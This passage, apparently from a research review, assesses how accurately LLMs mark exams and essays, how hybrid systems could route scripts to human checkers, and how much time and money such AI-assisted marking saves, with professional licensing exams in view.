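| University | Essays | Type of work | Same degree band | Average gap (out of 100) | Weighted kappa |
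|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | Mixed | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The Cambridge row is the most relevant to a professional exam because those students wrote under supervision. OpRaise judged the Cambridge kappa to be close to what two human markers would achieve, and the kappas at the other two universities to be below that level. But the human benchmark was for essays in general. Each essay in the study had only one official mark, so the researchers could not measure how far two people would have disagreed about it.

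In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Google, all now superseded, on 1,545 essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's national exams. Year 9 pupils wrote 781 of the essays and year 12 pupils wrote 764. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria, for a total of up to 27 marks.

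On the year 9 essays, the average error ranged from 2.66 marks for GPT-4o to 4.24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The year 12 essays were harder for the AI to mark. GPT-4.1's average mark was 4.68 higher than the human average of 13.92, a difference of about a third. Telling it to be less lenient only reduced the gap to 4.27 marks.

The researchers also checked how often the AI's total was one the two human markers might plausibly have given. For each essay, they added up the lower of the two human marks on every criterion, then did the same with the higher marks. The AI's total fell between these limits for 46% to 68% of year 9 essays, depending on the model, and for 36% to 55% of year 12 essays. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion, which describes the AI as "always staying within the human score range".

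Human marking of these exams is also far from perfect. In the real year 12 exam in 2024, two people marked each of 7,672 essays independently, and 8.5% of the essays needed a third reading because the two marks were too far apart. Of the 96 candidates who appealed that year, 60% got a higher mark.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) provides some of the most useful evidence for exams like SQE2, where assessors grade each criterion separately. It tested open-weight models on large public collections of essays. When the models gave American school essays a single overall mark, the best reached a weighted kappa of 0.60, compared with the 0.745 that Crossley and colleagues reported for humans on similar essays. When the models marked six criteria separately, on a different set of essays by people learning English, the best kappa was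 only 0.32. The best model in both cases was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, so newer models may do better, but a good result for overall marks does not show that an AI can mark the separate criteria.

The study *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* compared two versions of ChatGPT with human markers on 50 bioscience essays. The overall marks were often broadly similar, but Cardiff University, in its account of the research, advises against relying on LLMs to grade extended work.

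It is hard to know how accurately AI would mark professional writing tasks. A letter of advice to a client contains points of law that are right or wrong, so an AI might mark it more accurately than a psychology essay. But the letter also calls for judgement about what the client needs to hear, which is more like what makes essays hard to mark.

### Errors a checker could spot in a single script

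Some errors are visible in the answer itself, at least to a checker who reads it properly.

**Misread handwriting and drawings.** AlGhamdi found that Claude Code sometimes counted a multiple-choice option that the student had crossed out. On a question that asked for drawings, the student's nearby notes sometimes influenced its comments. Drawings were its weakest area overall. It gave the same mark as the lecturer on 11 of 20, and when it marked another 15 twice, the two marks matched on only five. A checker needs to see the original page to catch such errors, because a transcript would repeat them.

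The same AI gave marks to answers that contained the expected terms but showed no understanding. One question asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about screen refresh rates, and the AI tended to reward correct definitions even when the student never addressed the advice. Weighted kappa on the question's two parts was only 0.26 and 0.15, although the AI's exam totals correlated closely with the lecturer's. In a licensing exam, someone who has memorised the vocabulary but cannot apply it could pass because of this error.

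**Unusual but correct answers.** AI markers may also refuse credit for sound work because its form is unexpected. Sapkota and Murshed found that models given stricter instructions sometimes failed to recognise valid partial reasoning in mathematics. More generous instructions reduced the average error for all six models. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not count how many unusual answers the AI mismarked. An exam body could test this by writing correct answers in unexpected forms and checking what marks the AI gives them.

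Some AI marks contradict the explanations that come with them. Habibullah and colleagues examined two open-weight models that had received the harsh instructions. When these models gave work a zero, the explanation listed partial credit 20% of the time for one model and 43% for the other. A checker who skims the explanation might assume that the mark follows from it.

Candidates may also write text meant to influence the marker.

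### Errors that only show up across many scripts

Other errors are too small or too regular to notice in one answer. A checker who sees a 12 that should have been an 11 will probably think it reasonable, and may accept the same one-mark error in the next hundred answers.

**Leniency and severity.** Some AI markers are too generous and others are too severe. Claude Opus 4.6 was too generous on the Saudi exam, while GPT-5.4 was 4.45 marks too severe on average on the computer vision exam. An exam body can estimate this bias from a sample of scripts with reference marks and correct for it. Kucia and colleagues found that a very small sample was often enough to detect that a model was too harsh on criteria such as grammar, but content and organisation usually needed a much larger one.

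However, a correction removes only the average error. On the Estonian year 9 essays, OpenAI's o4-mini had an average shift of 0.00 because its generous and harsh errors balanced. That left nothing to correct, but its mark for a typical essay was still out by 2.68.

**Avoiding the top and bottom of the scale.** All three models in the OpRaise study gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than people did. They gave several marks fewer to essays that people gave 75, and several marks more to essays that people gave 50. AI and human marks agreed on average somewhere between the high 50s and the low 60s. Instructions warning the models about this tendency did not eliminate it.

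Top marks rarely matter in a licensing exam, but pulling marks towards the middle can still change who passes. If an AI moved every mark 30% closer to 60 and the pass mark were 50, a candidate who deserved 46 would get 50.2 and pass. If the pass mark were above 60, the same shift would fail some candidates who deserved to pass.

Combining several models does not solve the problem, because they share it. In the OpRaise study, the models agreed with each other much better than with people, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. Agreement from a second AI is therefore weaker evidence that a mark is right than agreement from a person.

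**Style and length.** The same researchers found that AI marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, while human marks hardly did. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT and Llama models on essays by school pupils and learners of English. Those models gave higher marks than people did to short, undeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer essays with small mistakes in grammar or spelling. The two studies used different models and different kinds of writer, so both may be right, and an exam body cannot assume that its own AI will have either bias.

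AI marks can fall further below human marks for some groups of candidates than for others. Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, tested GPT-4o for the American testing organisation ETS. According to the Hechinger Report, which described a draft of their analysis, GPT-4o gave 13,121 school essays an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, while human markers gave them 3.7. The AI's average was about 0.9 below the human average for white, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 below for Asian American students. Neither the AI nor the human markers knew the students' ethnicity.

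The researchers could not explain the extra penalty. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o rarely gives high marks. People gave 732 essays the top mark, while GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American students had the highest human marks on average, so this would lower their marks the most. If this is the reason, GPT-4o should mark them no lower than other students whose essays deserved the same mark. If it still marks them lower, something else about their writing is affecting the marks.

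GPT-4o has long been superseded, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about current models. The direction also varies between systems. An older ETS system, e-rater, tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human markers did. Each new system needs its own test, but researchers often lack the data for one. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* proposes that an AI should be accurate enough for every group, be about equally accurate for all of them, and not mark any group too high or too low, but the essays used in that study came without demographic information.

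In professional exams, candidates who write in a second language are an obvious group to check. Kucia and colleagues found that models often marked grammar and similar criteria more harshly than people did, including in essays by English learners. If weak grammar also lowers the marks models give for professional knowledge, a doctor or solicitor who trained abroad could fail because of their English.

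A supplier's newer model does not always mark better than the one it replaces. In the medical study, GPT-5 agreed with the doctors less closely than the older o3 did. But on the computer vision exam, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 roughly halved the average error.

A model update can change exam results even if accuracy stays about the same. On the Estonian year 9 essays, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had similar average errors, at 2.66 and 2.94 marks, but GPT-4.1 gave each essay 1.25 marks more on average. If an exam body switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept its pass mark, more candidates would pass, and the checkers could not tell why from the scripts they were checking.

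## How does a system choose which scripts a person must check?

Under routing, a rule sends some scripts to a person, and the AI's mark stands on the rest. The safety of this design therefore depends mostly on how many of the AI's errors are in the scripts that people check.

Suppose an exam has 10,000 scripts. The AI makes a serious marking error on 600 of them, and the exam body can send 2,000 scripts to people for checking. For simplicity, assume the checkers correct every error in the scripts they receive.

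| How the exam body picks the 2,000 scripts | Errors among them | Errors left in the other 8,000 | Error rate in those 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a rule that picks up 60% of the errors | 360 | 240 | 3% |
| By a rule that picks up 30% of the errors | 180 | 420 | 5.25% |
| At random | 120 | 480 | 6% |

All three methods cost about the same, but the weaker rule leaves only 60 fewer errors than picking scripts at random. Even with the better rule, 1,640 of the 2,000 scripts sent to people have no serious marking error. An exam body that reports only the share of scripts its examiners mark has therefore not shown that its process is safe.

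### The model's own confidence

The simplest method is to ask the AI to rate its confidence in each mark, perhaps from 1 to 10, and send people every answer with a rating below a chosen threshold. A related method uses the probability the model assigned to the word it chose, such as "yes" or "no", when marking.

Either figure is easier to use if it is calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy. Of all the marks with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure this, testers sort the marks into bands by confidence and compare the two figures in each band:

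expected calibration error = the sum, over all bands, of (share of marks in the band) × (gap between average confidence and accuracy in the band)

Suppose half the marks have 90% confidence but only 80% of them are right, and the other half have 70% confidence but only 65% are right. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

Confidence scores need to be lower for wrong marks than for right ones, as well as being well calibrated. In the invented exam, an AI that gave every mark 94% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, since 9,400 of the 10,000 marks have no serious error, but the exam body could not use those scores to choose which scripts a person should check.

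Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested both properties with seven open-weight models and about 22,800 answers to science questions. The models decided whether each answer met one point in the mark scheme. Stated confidence was the best calibrated signal, with an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.235 for word probabilities and 0.229 for agreement among five repeated marks. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an error of 0.100. However, it was much less good at separating right marks from wrong ones, averaging 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

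A higher threshold sends more answers to people and leaves fewer errors among the rest. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues allowed an error rate of 5% among the marks that no person would see, their best runs could accept only 11% to 20% of the AI's marks, and people would have had to mark everything else. These models were wrong about a quarter of the time, so a system could probably accept more marks from a more accurate AI.

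An exam body also has to set its threshold from data rather than intuition. It needs a set of answers from its own exam with reference marks, so it can check how closely the AI's marks match them at each confidence level. In the same study, 86% of the stated confidences and word probabilities were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would have sent almost no answers to human markers.

### Repeated marks from one model

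An exam body can also have the AI mark each answer several times and treat a wide spread of marks as a warning. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tried this on a programming course at the University of Amsterdam, using 46 students' answers to 130 questions. Their method has four steps:

1. The model marks the same answer 20 times.
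2. The most frequent mark becomes the provisional mark.
3. The share of the 20 runs that gave this mark becomes the certainty. If 14 runs agree, certainty is 70%.
4. If certainty is below the threshold, a person marks the answer.

Up to four people had marked each answer, and their most common mark served as the reference. The researchers tuned thresholds on the first assignment, then used the middle value, 70%, for the other four assignments.

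The researchers report that the method cut human marking time by 40% to 90%, but the largest savings did not bring the best accuracy. On the four later assignments, the small model gpt-oss-20b saved 78% to 87% of the time, but only 52% to 80% of the assignment grades fell within the range that the human markers' marks would have produced. When the researchers pooled the marks of three small OpenAI models, 85% to 91% of grades fell within that range, but the time saving dropped to between 26% and 58%.

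The single models did worse because many of their wrong marks had high certainty. Repeated marking exposes only errors that vary between runs. If a model misreads the mark scheme the same way every time, all 20 marks agree.

Unanimous wrong decisions seem to be common. In the science study, 89.5% of the five-run votes were unanimous. The models were wrong about a quarter of the time and only about a tenth of the votes were split, so more than half of the wrong decisions must have been unanimous.

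Newer models are also very consistent. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested several on 900 conversations in which American high-school students explained their mathematics to an AI assistant at the education charity Khan Academy. Three people had marked each conversation. The table shows the results when each model marked every conversation seven times with little or no step-by-step reasoning. It uses ordinary kappa because each criterion was either met or not met.

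| Model | Agreement with itself | Agreement of its majority mark with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The two most consistent models agreed least with people. The differences in the last column are small, but they give no reason to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy. Nor do the results from the liver and digestive medicine exams in Paris, where Sidali and colleagues found that GPT-5 and o3 were equally consistent when they marked the answers twice (weighted kappa 0.85), although o3's marks were closer to the doctors'.

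The wording of a mark scheme can cause errors of this kind. Under one scheme in the Amsterdam course, students lost a point if they did not "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you cannot divide by 0, and it marked 45% of answers to that question wrongly. After the researchers reworded the scheme, other models marked 14% wrongly. Part of the improvement may be due to the change of models, but rewording the scheme addresses such an error more directly than marking the answer another 20 times.

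### Disagreement between several models

Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes, so disagreement between them can expose an error that one model makes every time. Korthals and colleagues tested this by combining GPT-5 with two weaker models, Codestral and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the results for the overall course grade.

| Method | Human marking time saved | Course grades within the human range |
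|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, no human marking | All | 78% |
| GPT-5 alone, uncertain answers to people | About 93% | 87% |
| Three models, no human marking | All | 24% |
| Three models, uncertain answers to people | About 40% | 96% |

Adding the weaker models to GPT-5 made the automatic marks much worse but improved the choice of which scripts people should check. With GPT-5 alone, six of the 46 students received a grade outside the human range, compared with two when all three models were used. However, using all three meant that people had to do about 60% of the original marking, rather than 7%.

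These results probably overstate how well the method works. For each answer sent to a person, the researchers replaced the AI's mark with one that a randomly chosen human marker had already given, rather than having the answer marked again. The same human marks defined the reference mark and the acceptable range of grades, so sending more answers to people was almost bound to bring the grades into range. The markers had also worked without seeing an AI mark, so the study does not show how well checkers would do if they could see one.

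The five-model voting project from the University of North Carolina Greensboro relies on the same idea. Its entry on the e-Assessment Association's page claims that the score is "highly accurate" when the models agree. The project's paper is *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026). According to Frohn, it tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen model on short answers worth a few points each. Having one model mark five times improved weighted kappa by less than 1%, which could have been chance. Combining the five models helped more, but average weighted kappa was no higher than 0.60.

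That average includes answers on which the models disagreed, so it does not refute the claim in the award entry. Marks could be much more accurate on answers where all the models agreed. But the entry gives neither the error rate for unanimous marks nor the share of work on which the models disagreed. A professional body would need both figures for current models, since newer versions have replaced those in the study.

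Voting cannot expose an error that all the models share, such as the pull towards middle marks in the OpRaise study. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026), another essay study, found that the three systems gave higher marks than people did and were consistent with one another, but agreed only moderately with the human markers. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* found a similar gap in ratings of AI-written health information, where average kappa was 0.53 between two models but 0.22 between a model and a person.

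### Unusual answers

Other rules depend on the candidate's answer rather than the AI's behaviour. Software can flag an answer that is very short, off topic, in another language or unlike earlier answers to the question. This can help candidates who give correct but uncommon answers, which GPT-4o sometimes penalised in the Amsterdam course.

However, an AI can also mismark an answer that looks normal. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) describes a question at ETH Zurich that asked for the equation for making sodium hydride. OpenAI's o4-mini gave full marks to an equation that had the right substances but the wrong electrical charges. A filter for unusual answers would be unlikely to pick it out. In a law exam, the equivalent might be a well-organised letter of advice that relies on a repealed statute.

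### Three rules tested on a chemistry exam

The ETH Zurich study covers 296 students and 13,616 answers to parts of questions. Teaching assistants had marked the exam in the normal way, with one person marking each part, and their marks served as the reference. Without any routing, o4-mini gave exactly the same mark as the assistants on 64% of answers. The researchers then tried three rules for deciding which of its marks to accept.

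**Question type.** The first rule sends every answer that involves drawing or plotting a graph to a person. The AI matched the assistants' mark on only 33% of answers to the graph question, compared with 74% of short written answers. The rule treats all candidates alike, but it doesn't catch errors on the remaining questions.

**Surprising marks.** Another rule compares each mark with what the candidate's other results would predict. It uses a standard statistical model of test scores:

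expected share of the marks = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the candidate's estimated ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose a strong candidate should get about 90% of the marks on a question, but the AI awards 20%. The gap is 70 percentage points, so if the limit is 50, a person marks the answer.

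With that limit, the exam body could accept 85% of the AI's marks. Total scores then tracked the assistants' totals more closely, but exact agreement on single answers was still 64%. The rule misses any marking error that seems plausible for the candidate. It can also be unfair. If a strong and a weak candidate write the same correct answer and the AI wrongly gives both zero, a person will check the strong candidate's mark but may not check the weak candidate's.

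**Low marks.** The last rule accepts the AI's mark only if it is high enough, and sends scripts with lower marks to a person. The researchers tried it because earlier studies suggested that AI is more likely to deny credit for correct work than to reward wrong answers.

| AI marks accepted | Share of all answers | Accepted marks that were too low | Accepted marks that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
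| All | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| At least half the available marks | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| At least 80% of the available marks | 28% | 1% | 22% |
| Full marks only | 27% | 0% | 20% |

Having people check only the answers to which the AI gave less than half marks protects candidates from harsh marking, but leaves most of the generous errors uncorrected. People then see nearly four-fifths of the marks that were too low, but only about one in six of the marks that were too high. Students rarely complain about marks they did not earn, as Cvengros and Kortemeyer point out, so appeals are unlikely to reveal the generous errors later.

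Having people check only low marks may be acceptable in a university exam, but in a licensing exam it would leave in place the errors that help incompetent candidates to pass. A professional body could have people check high marks instead, but then marks that were wrongly low would go uncorrected. It could also have them check both, but that would use up most of the time saved.

### Closeness to the pass mark

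Another signal is how close a candidate's AI total is to the pass mark. The exam body has to decide how wide a range of totals to send to people. If the pass mark is 60 and the range is 55 to 65, a candidate who deserves 58 but gets 66 from the AI would pass unchecked.

In the ETH Zurich study, o4-mini marked the exam five times, and its totals for the same student typically differed by about two points out of 60 between runs. The researchers estimate that about one difference in twenty would be larger than 5.33 points. These figures cover only random variation, not any consistent harshness or generosity, which would be additional.

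A wide range means people must check many scripts if many candidates score near the pass mark. An exam body could narrow the range by averaging several runs, which the researchers estimate would cut the 5.33-point figure to 2.39. But averaging would not reduce a consistent bias.

### Why some unrouted scripts also need checking

An exam body can combine these signals and send a script to a person if any of them flags it. This would still miss an error if every model gave an ordinary-looking answer the same wrong mark with high confidence and the candidate's total was well away from the pass mark.

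Checking the routed scripts cannot show how many such errors there are. Suppose people find 180 serious errors among the 2,000 scripts they mark in the invented exam. Those scripts would look the same whether the AI made 200 serious errors in total, which would leave 20 undetected and make the rule excellent, or 600, which would leave 420.

The exam body can estimate how many serious errors remain by having people mark a random sample of the scripts that the rule did not select. If 20 of 8,000 unselected scripts contain a serious error, a sample of 400 would include about one of them. If 420 do, it would include about 21. The body needs a larger sample to prove a lower error rate. The people who mark the sample should not see the AI's marks, or they may repeat its errors.

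The same sample can reveal a consistent bias in the AI's marks, but only if it is random. If examiners choose scripts that look doubtful to them, they will probably miss the same ordinary-looking errors that the software misses.

### When routing works better for some candidates than others

The same confidence figure can correspond to different levels of accuracy for different answers. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that the link between confidence and accuracy often changed with features of the individual response, but much less often with features of the question. They did not compare groups of students. But if, for example, candidates who trained abroad tend to organise their answers differently, 90% confidence might mean 90% accuracy for most candidates and much lower accuracy for those who trained abroad.

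Korthals and colleagues also found that some students' answers were easier to mark correctly than others', and warned that this could lead to biased grading. The study included 46 students, too few to establish whether particular groups were at a disadvantage.

An overall error rate can hide a difference between groups of candidates. In the invented exam, the better rule leaves 240 errors in the 8,000 unseen scripts, a rate of 3%. If 800 of those scripts come from candidates writing in a second language and account for 64 of the errors, the error rate is 8% for those candidates and 2.4% for everyone else.

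A random sample of 400 unseen scripts would include only about 40 from this group, with perhaps three serious errors among them. That is too few to measure the group's error rate well, so the exam body would need to sample small groups more heavily. If it confirmed a gap in error rates, it could raise the confidence threshold for all candidates until the error rate was acceptable in every group. People would then have to check more scripts, but the same rule would apply to everyone. Raising the threshold would help only if the group's wrong marks had lower confidence than its right ones. Otherwise, people would have to mark the affected questions for all candidates.

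## How much marking time and money does a hybrid process save?

When people check every AI mark, the measured savings in marking time range from nothing to about 60%. None of these measurements comes from a licensing exam, and most leave out the work of setting up and testing the AI. On a small exam, that work can easily take more time than the AI saves.

### A timed comparison in mathematics

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) reports how long AI pre-marking with full human checking took in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students sat six supervised ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises. The stakes were low because the six tests together could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

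OpenAI's GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed mark scheme. The highest of the five marks became the provisional mark. A checker then saw the student's answer, all five marks and the AI's reasoning, and accepted or changed the provisional mark.

Six experienced graders took part in the timing study, which used six questions from three of the tests. Each grader worked on two questions, marking 30 answers at a time, once unaided and once with the AI's marks. Some started unaided and others with the AI, so that practice would not favour either method. Everyone first marked 15 untimed answers to get used to the question.

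Marking with the AI took 23.3% less time on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 40.5%, so the true saving could be close to nothing. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 16%, but its abstract and results both give 23%. The raw timings also vary a lot. One grader was 42% faster with the AI on one question, while another was 32% slower. Graders were slower with the AI in two of the 12 comparisons, and in both the grader had used the AI before marking unaided.

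In total, the graders spent 3 hours 14 minutes marking unaided and 2 hours 35 minutes marking with the AI, a reduction of 20%. The average time per answer fell from about 32 seconds to about 26. The published reduction is slightly larger because it averages the percentage changes rather than the minutes.

These timings cover only marking, not scanning, matching scripts to students or writing the mark schemes. Graders in both conditions worked on scanned answers. The researchers say this makes their estimate conservative, because marking on paper takes longer. But many professional exams already have typed answers on screen, so they would gain nothing extra from giving up paper.

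The answers were also very short. A checker has to read each answer even if an AI has already marked it, so the saving could be smaller for a long letter of legal advice, where reading takes up much of the marking time.

A faster process is only useful if the marks are as good. On most questions, graders who saw the AI's marks agreed with them about as closely as unaided graders agreed with each other, or more closely. But seeing the AI's marks could have raised agreement even where the AI was wrong.

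### Larger savings, and a trial that found none

Stephenson, Morrigan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, found a much larger saving on a British course for physician associates, who treat patients under supervision. Twenty students each answered four short pharmacology questions in a voluntary quiz. A customised ChatGPT, built mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, drafted marks and feedback, and a member of staff reviewed them all before students saw them.

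The AI took 34 seconds per quiz, about 15 times as fast as the staff member, who took 508 seconds. However, reviewing and correcting the AI's output took 56 minutes for the 20 quizzes. The whole process took about 67 minutes, compared with an estimated 2.8 hours by hand, a saving of 60%. Staff had to amend 8 of the 20 feedback files. Four contained major errors, typically a missing side effect or warning about who should not take a drug. One person supplied all the staff timings, so another reviewer might have been much slower or faster.

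Much of this saving probably came from having less feedback to write. A person who marks by hand has to write feedback for each student, whereas a reviewer can keep most of the AI's draft. Examiners who only record marks or grades would save less this way, so the Brussels result is probably a better guide to a licensing exam.

Staff may not finish marking sooner when an AI drafts feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in an economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each teaching assistant marked one assignment with suggestions from GPT-4o and another without. They spent about as long on the marking with or without the AI. With it, they had to decide whether to use, edit or ignore each suggestion, and they gave students more feedback, averaging 286 words per essay compared with 157 without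 it.

Tom Moule of Jisc, a body that supports UK colleges and universities, sees this as a benefit. Jisc has been piloting AI marking and feedback tools, at 38 institutions according to its *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. Moule said AI may let academics "do more with the same" by giving richer feedback (Times Higher Education, *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, 2026). This would help students, but not a licensing body that wants to use fewer examiner hours.

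The largest saving claimed is for Safety Training Awards' swimming-teacher lesson plans, where marking that used to take an afternoon reportedly takes 30 minutes, including human review. According to the award entry on the e-Assessment Association's page, tutors used to spend up to an hour on one plan, and the AI takes an average of 8 seconds. If an afternoon means four hours, the new process takes an eighth of the old time, compared with about four-fifths in Brussels.

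Some of that difference may arise because the AI drafts the feedback, but the reviewers may also be reading much less carefully. We can't tell without an error rate.

Queen Mary Academy's *EduMark AI* reports that marking 40 engineering lab reports took about 230 minutes with AI and 610 by hand, a fall of 62%. The page does not explain how the team timed the work or whether the 230 minutes include the educators' review.

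Other published savings were calculated rather than measured. *Edhivo* (2026), which describes a university marking platform, calculates a 50% saving in marking time by assuming that a person needs five minutes to mark a student's answers and two and a half minutes to check the AI's marks. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) calculates savings of 40% to 80% with a formula that counts no staff time for answers that the AI marked correctly and with high confidence. To skip only those answers, staff would already need to know which of the confident marks were correct.

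There is little evidence on marking time in high-stakes exams. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared AI marks with official marks in a physics Olympiad, but lacked suitable logs of how long the human markers took.

### When does it pay to check everything?

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the basic problem. If a person puts significant effort into reviewing both the student's work and the AI's output, it is unclear why anyone would use the AI. An exam body can estimate whether it would still save time:

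time per script = share checked × (checking time + share disputed × adjudication time) + fixed validation time ÷ number of scripts

Validation time is the time people spend testing the AI against reference marks before the exam body relies on it. The share disputed is the proportion of checked scripts on which the checker and the AI differ enough to need a senior examiner.

In a hypothetical exam, an examiner needs 10 minutes to mark a script unaided and 6 minutes to check one marked by AI. Senior examiners adjudicate 5% of the checked scripts, at 10 minutes each. Validation takes 600 hours, enough for three senior examiners to mark 1,200 test scripts each.

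| Scripts | Share checked | Checking and adjudication, per script | Validation, per script | Total, per script | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 6.5 min | 36 min | 42.5 min | None |
| 10,000 | All | 6.5 min | 3.6 min | 10.1 min | None |
| 100,000 | All | 6.5 min | 0.36 min | 6.86 min | 31% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 1.95 min | 3.6 min | 5.55 min | 45% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 1.95 min | 0.36 min | 2.31 min | 77% |

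With full checking, the exam body breaks even at about 10,300 scripts. For 1,000 scripts, validation alone takes 600 hours, while examiners could mark the whole exam by hand in 167 hours. A small professional body could test the AI on fewer scripts, but it would know less about how well the AI marks.

The saving also depends heavily on how long checking takes. If checkers saved only 23% of the usual marking time, as in Brussels, each check would take 7.7 minutes. The saving on 100,000 scripts would fall to about 14%, and an exam with 10,000 scripts would take 18% longer than it does now. If a check took a third of the usual marking time, as the staff review did on the physician associate course, the saving would be about 26% even with 10,000 scripts.

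Disagreements between checkers and the AI can cancel the saving. If checkers disagreed with the AI on 40% of scripts and each of those scripts went to a second marker, as Williamson recommends, the second marking would add an average of 4 minutes to each 6-minute check. Full checking would then save nothing, however many scripts there were. Staff on the physician associate course amended 40% of the AI's feedback files, although each file covered four answers and some of the changes were minor.

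AI marking with full checking could save a lot of time in a large exam where checks are quick and disputes are few, so Williamson's conclusion that there is "no efficiency gain" is too strong as a general rule. But it is probably right for most small professional exams, and for any exam in which a proper check takes nearly as long as marking.

Checking 30% of scripts saves much more, but in the exam with 10,000 scripts it leaves 7,000 with only an AI mark. The saving is smaller if people mark the selected scripts without seeing the AI's marks, as they do in Texas, because each of those scripts would then take 10 minutes rather than 6. That would cut the saving on 10,000 scripts from 45% to about a third. Marking a random sample of the other scripts would reduce it further.

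### From hours to money

A hybrid process saves a smaller share of money than of time, because some of the remaining work needs senior examiners. Suppose an ordinary examiner costs £30 an hour and a senior examiner £60, and marking a script without AI costs £5. If examiners check all 100,000 scripts, each script costs £3.00 for the check, 50p for adjudication and 36p for validation, or £3.86 in total. The exam body saves 31% of the time but only 23% of the cost, before it pays for the AI. If it pays examiners by the script, it saves no money until it lowers the fee.

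The much larger savings in Texas depend on the state's millions of answers and on letting the engine's mark stand for most of them.

### Costs that the timings leave out

The formula includes the cost of validation only once, but an exam body may have to repeat it. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommend testing an AI marker on the new questions in every exam, since accuracy on old questions may not carry over. They call the extra human marking a "major hurdle" that "significantly reduces the benefits of autograding". Changing the model is another reason to test again.

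Suppose the invented exam has 100,000 scripts spread over ten sittings. If one validation covers all ten, full checking saves 31%. If the exam body has to spend 600 hours on validation at each sitting, full checking saves nothing.

Testing can take a long time even on a small scale. In the Michigan trial, an expert spent more than 13 hours checking GPT-4o's judgements on 60 essays, each with 35 criteria. That is about 13 minutes per essay.

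Examiners may also have to rewrite their mark schemes for the AI. An early mark scheme in Brussels gave four points out of ten for "factoring correctly" when finding a limit. The AI awarded credit for any factorisation in the answer, even if it didn't help solve the problem. The researchers improved the marking by splitting solutions into small steps, mostly worth two or three points each, and listing acceptable alternatives. They had to keep refining the mark schemes over the six tests.

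In Michigan, researchers and course staff replaced the criterion "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" with a specific point about economic losses that students had to explain. Rewriting criteria this way would be harder for an exam like SQE2, which relies on assessors' overall judgement. If the exam body broke that judgement into small steps to suit the AI, it would need evidence that the exam still measured the same skill.

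Handwritten exams need to be scanned and transcribed, and someone has to fix the failures. In Brussels, students filled in bubbles to give their student number, but the software sometimes misread faint or partly filled bubbles, so staff checked the numbers by hand. An exam with typed answers and electronic candidate numbers would avoid most of this work.

**Errors and appeals.** Correcting a serious problem with the AI's marks could take more time and money than the exam body had saved. In the invented exam with 10,000 scripts, checking 30% of them saves about 740 hours. If the exam body then found an error that nobody could explain and had people re-mark the 7,000 unchecked scripts, the re-marking would take almost 1,170 hours. The exam body would also have to find examiners at short notice, possibly after candidates had received their results. Individual appeals take time too, because a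 person may have to mark the answer from scratch.

### Losing examiners' expertise

Examiners learn to mark partly by marking. Williamson warns that widespread use of AI could greatly reduce the number of teachers who work as examiners, and that schools would lose some of the understanding of assessment that those teachers bring back. Fewer people could also take over if the AI failed during a short marking period. Williamson suggests that other training could replace marking experience, but that schools might give it a lower priority than live marking or lose the funding for it.

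A professional body faces the same risk with the solicitors or doctors who mark its exams. It relies on experienced examiners to set reference marks, settle disputes and notice when the AI is wrong. If new examiners only check AI marks, the body may eventually struggle to find people who can do this work.

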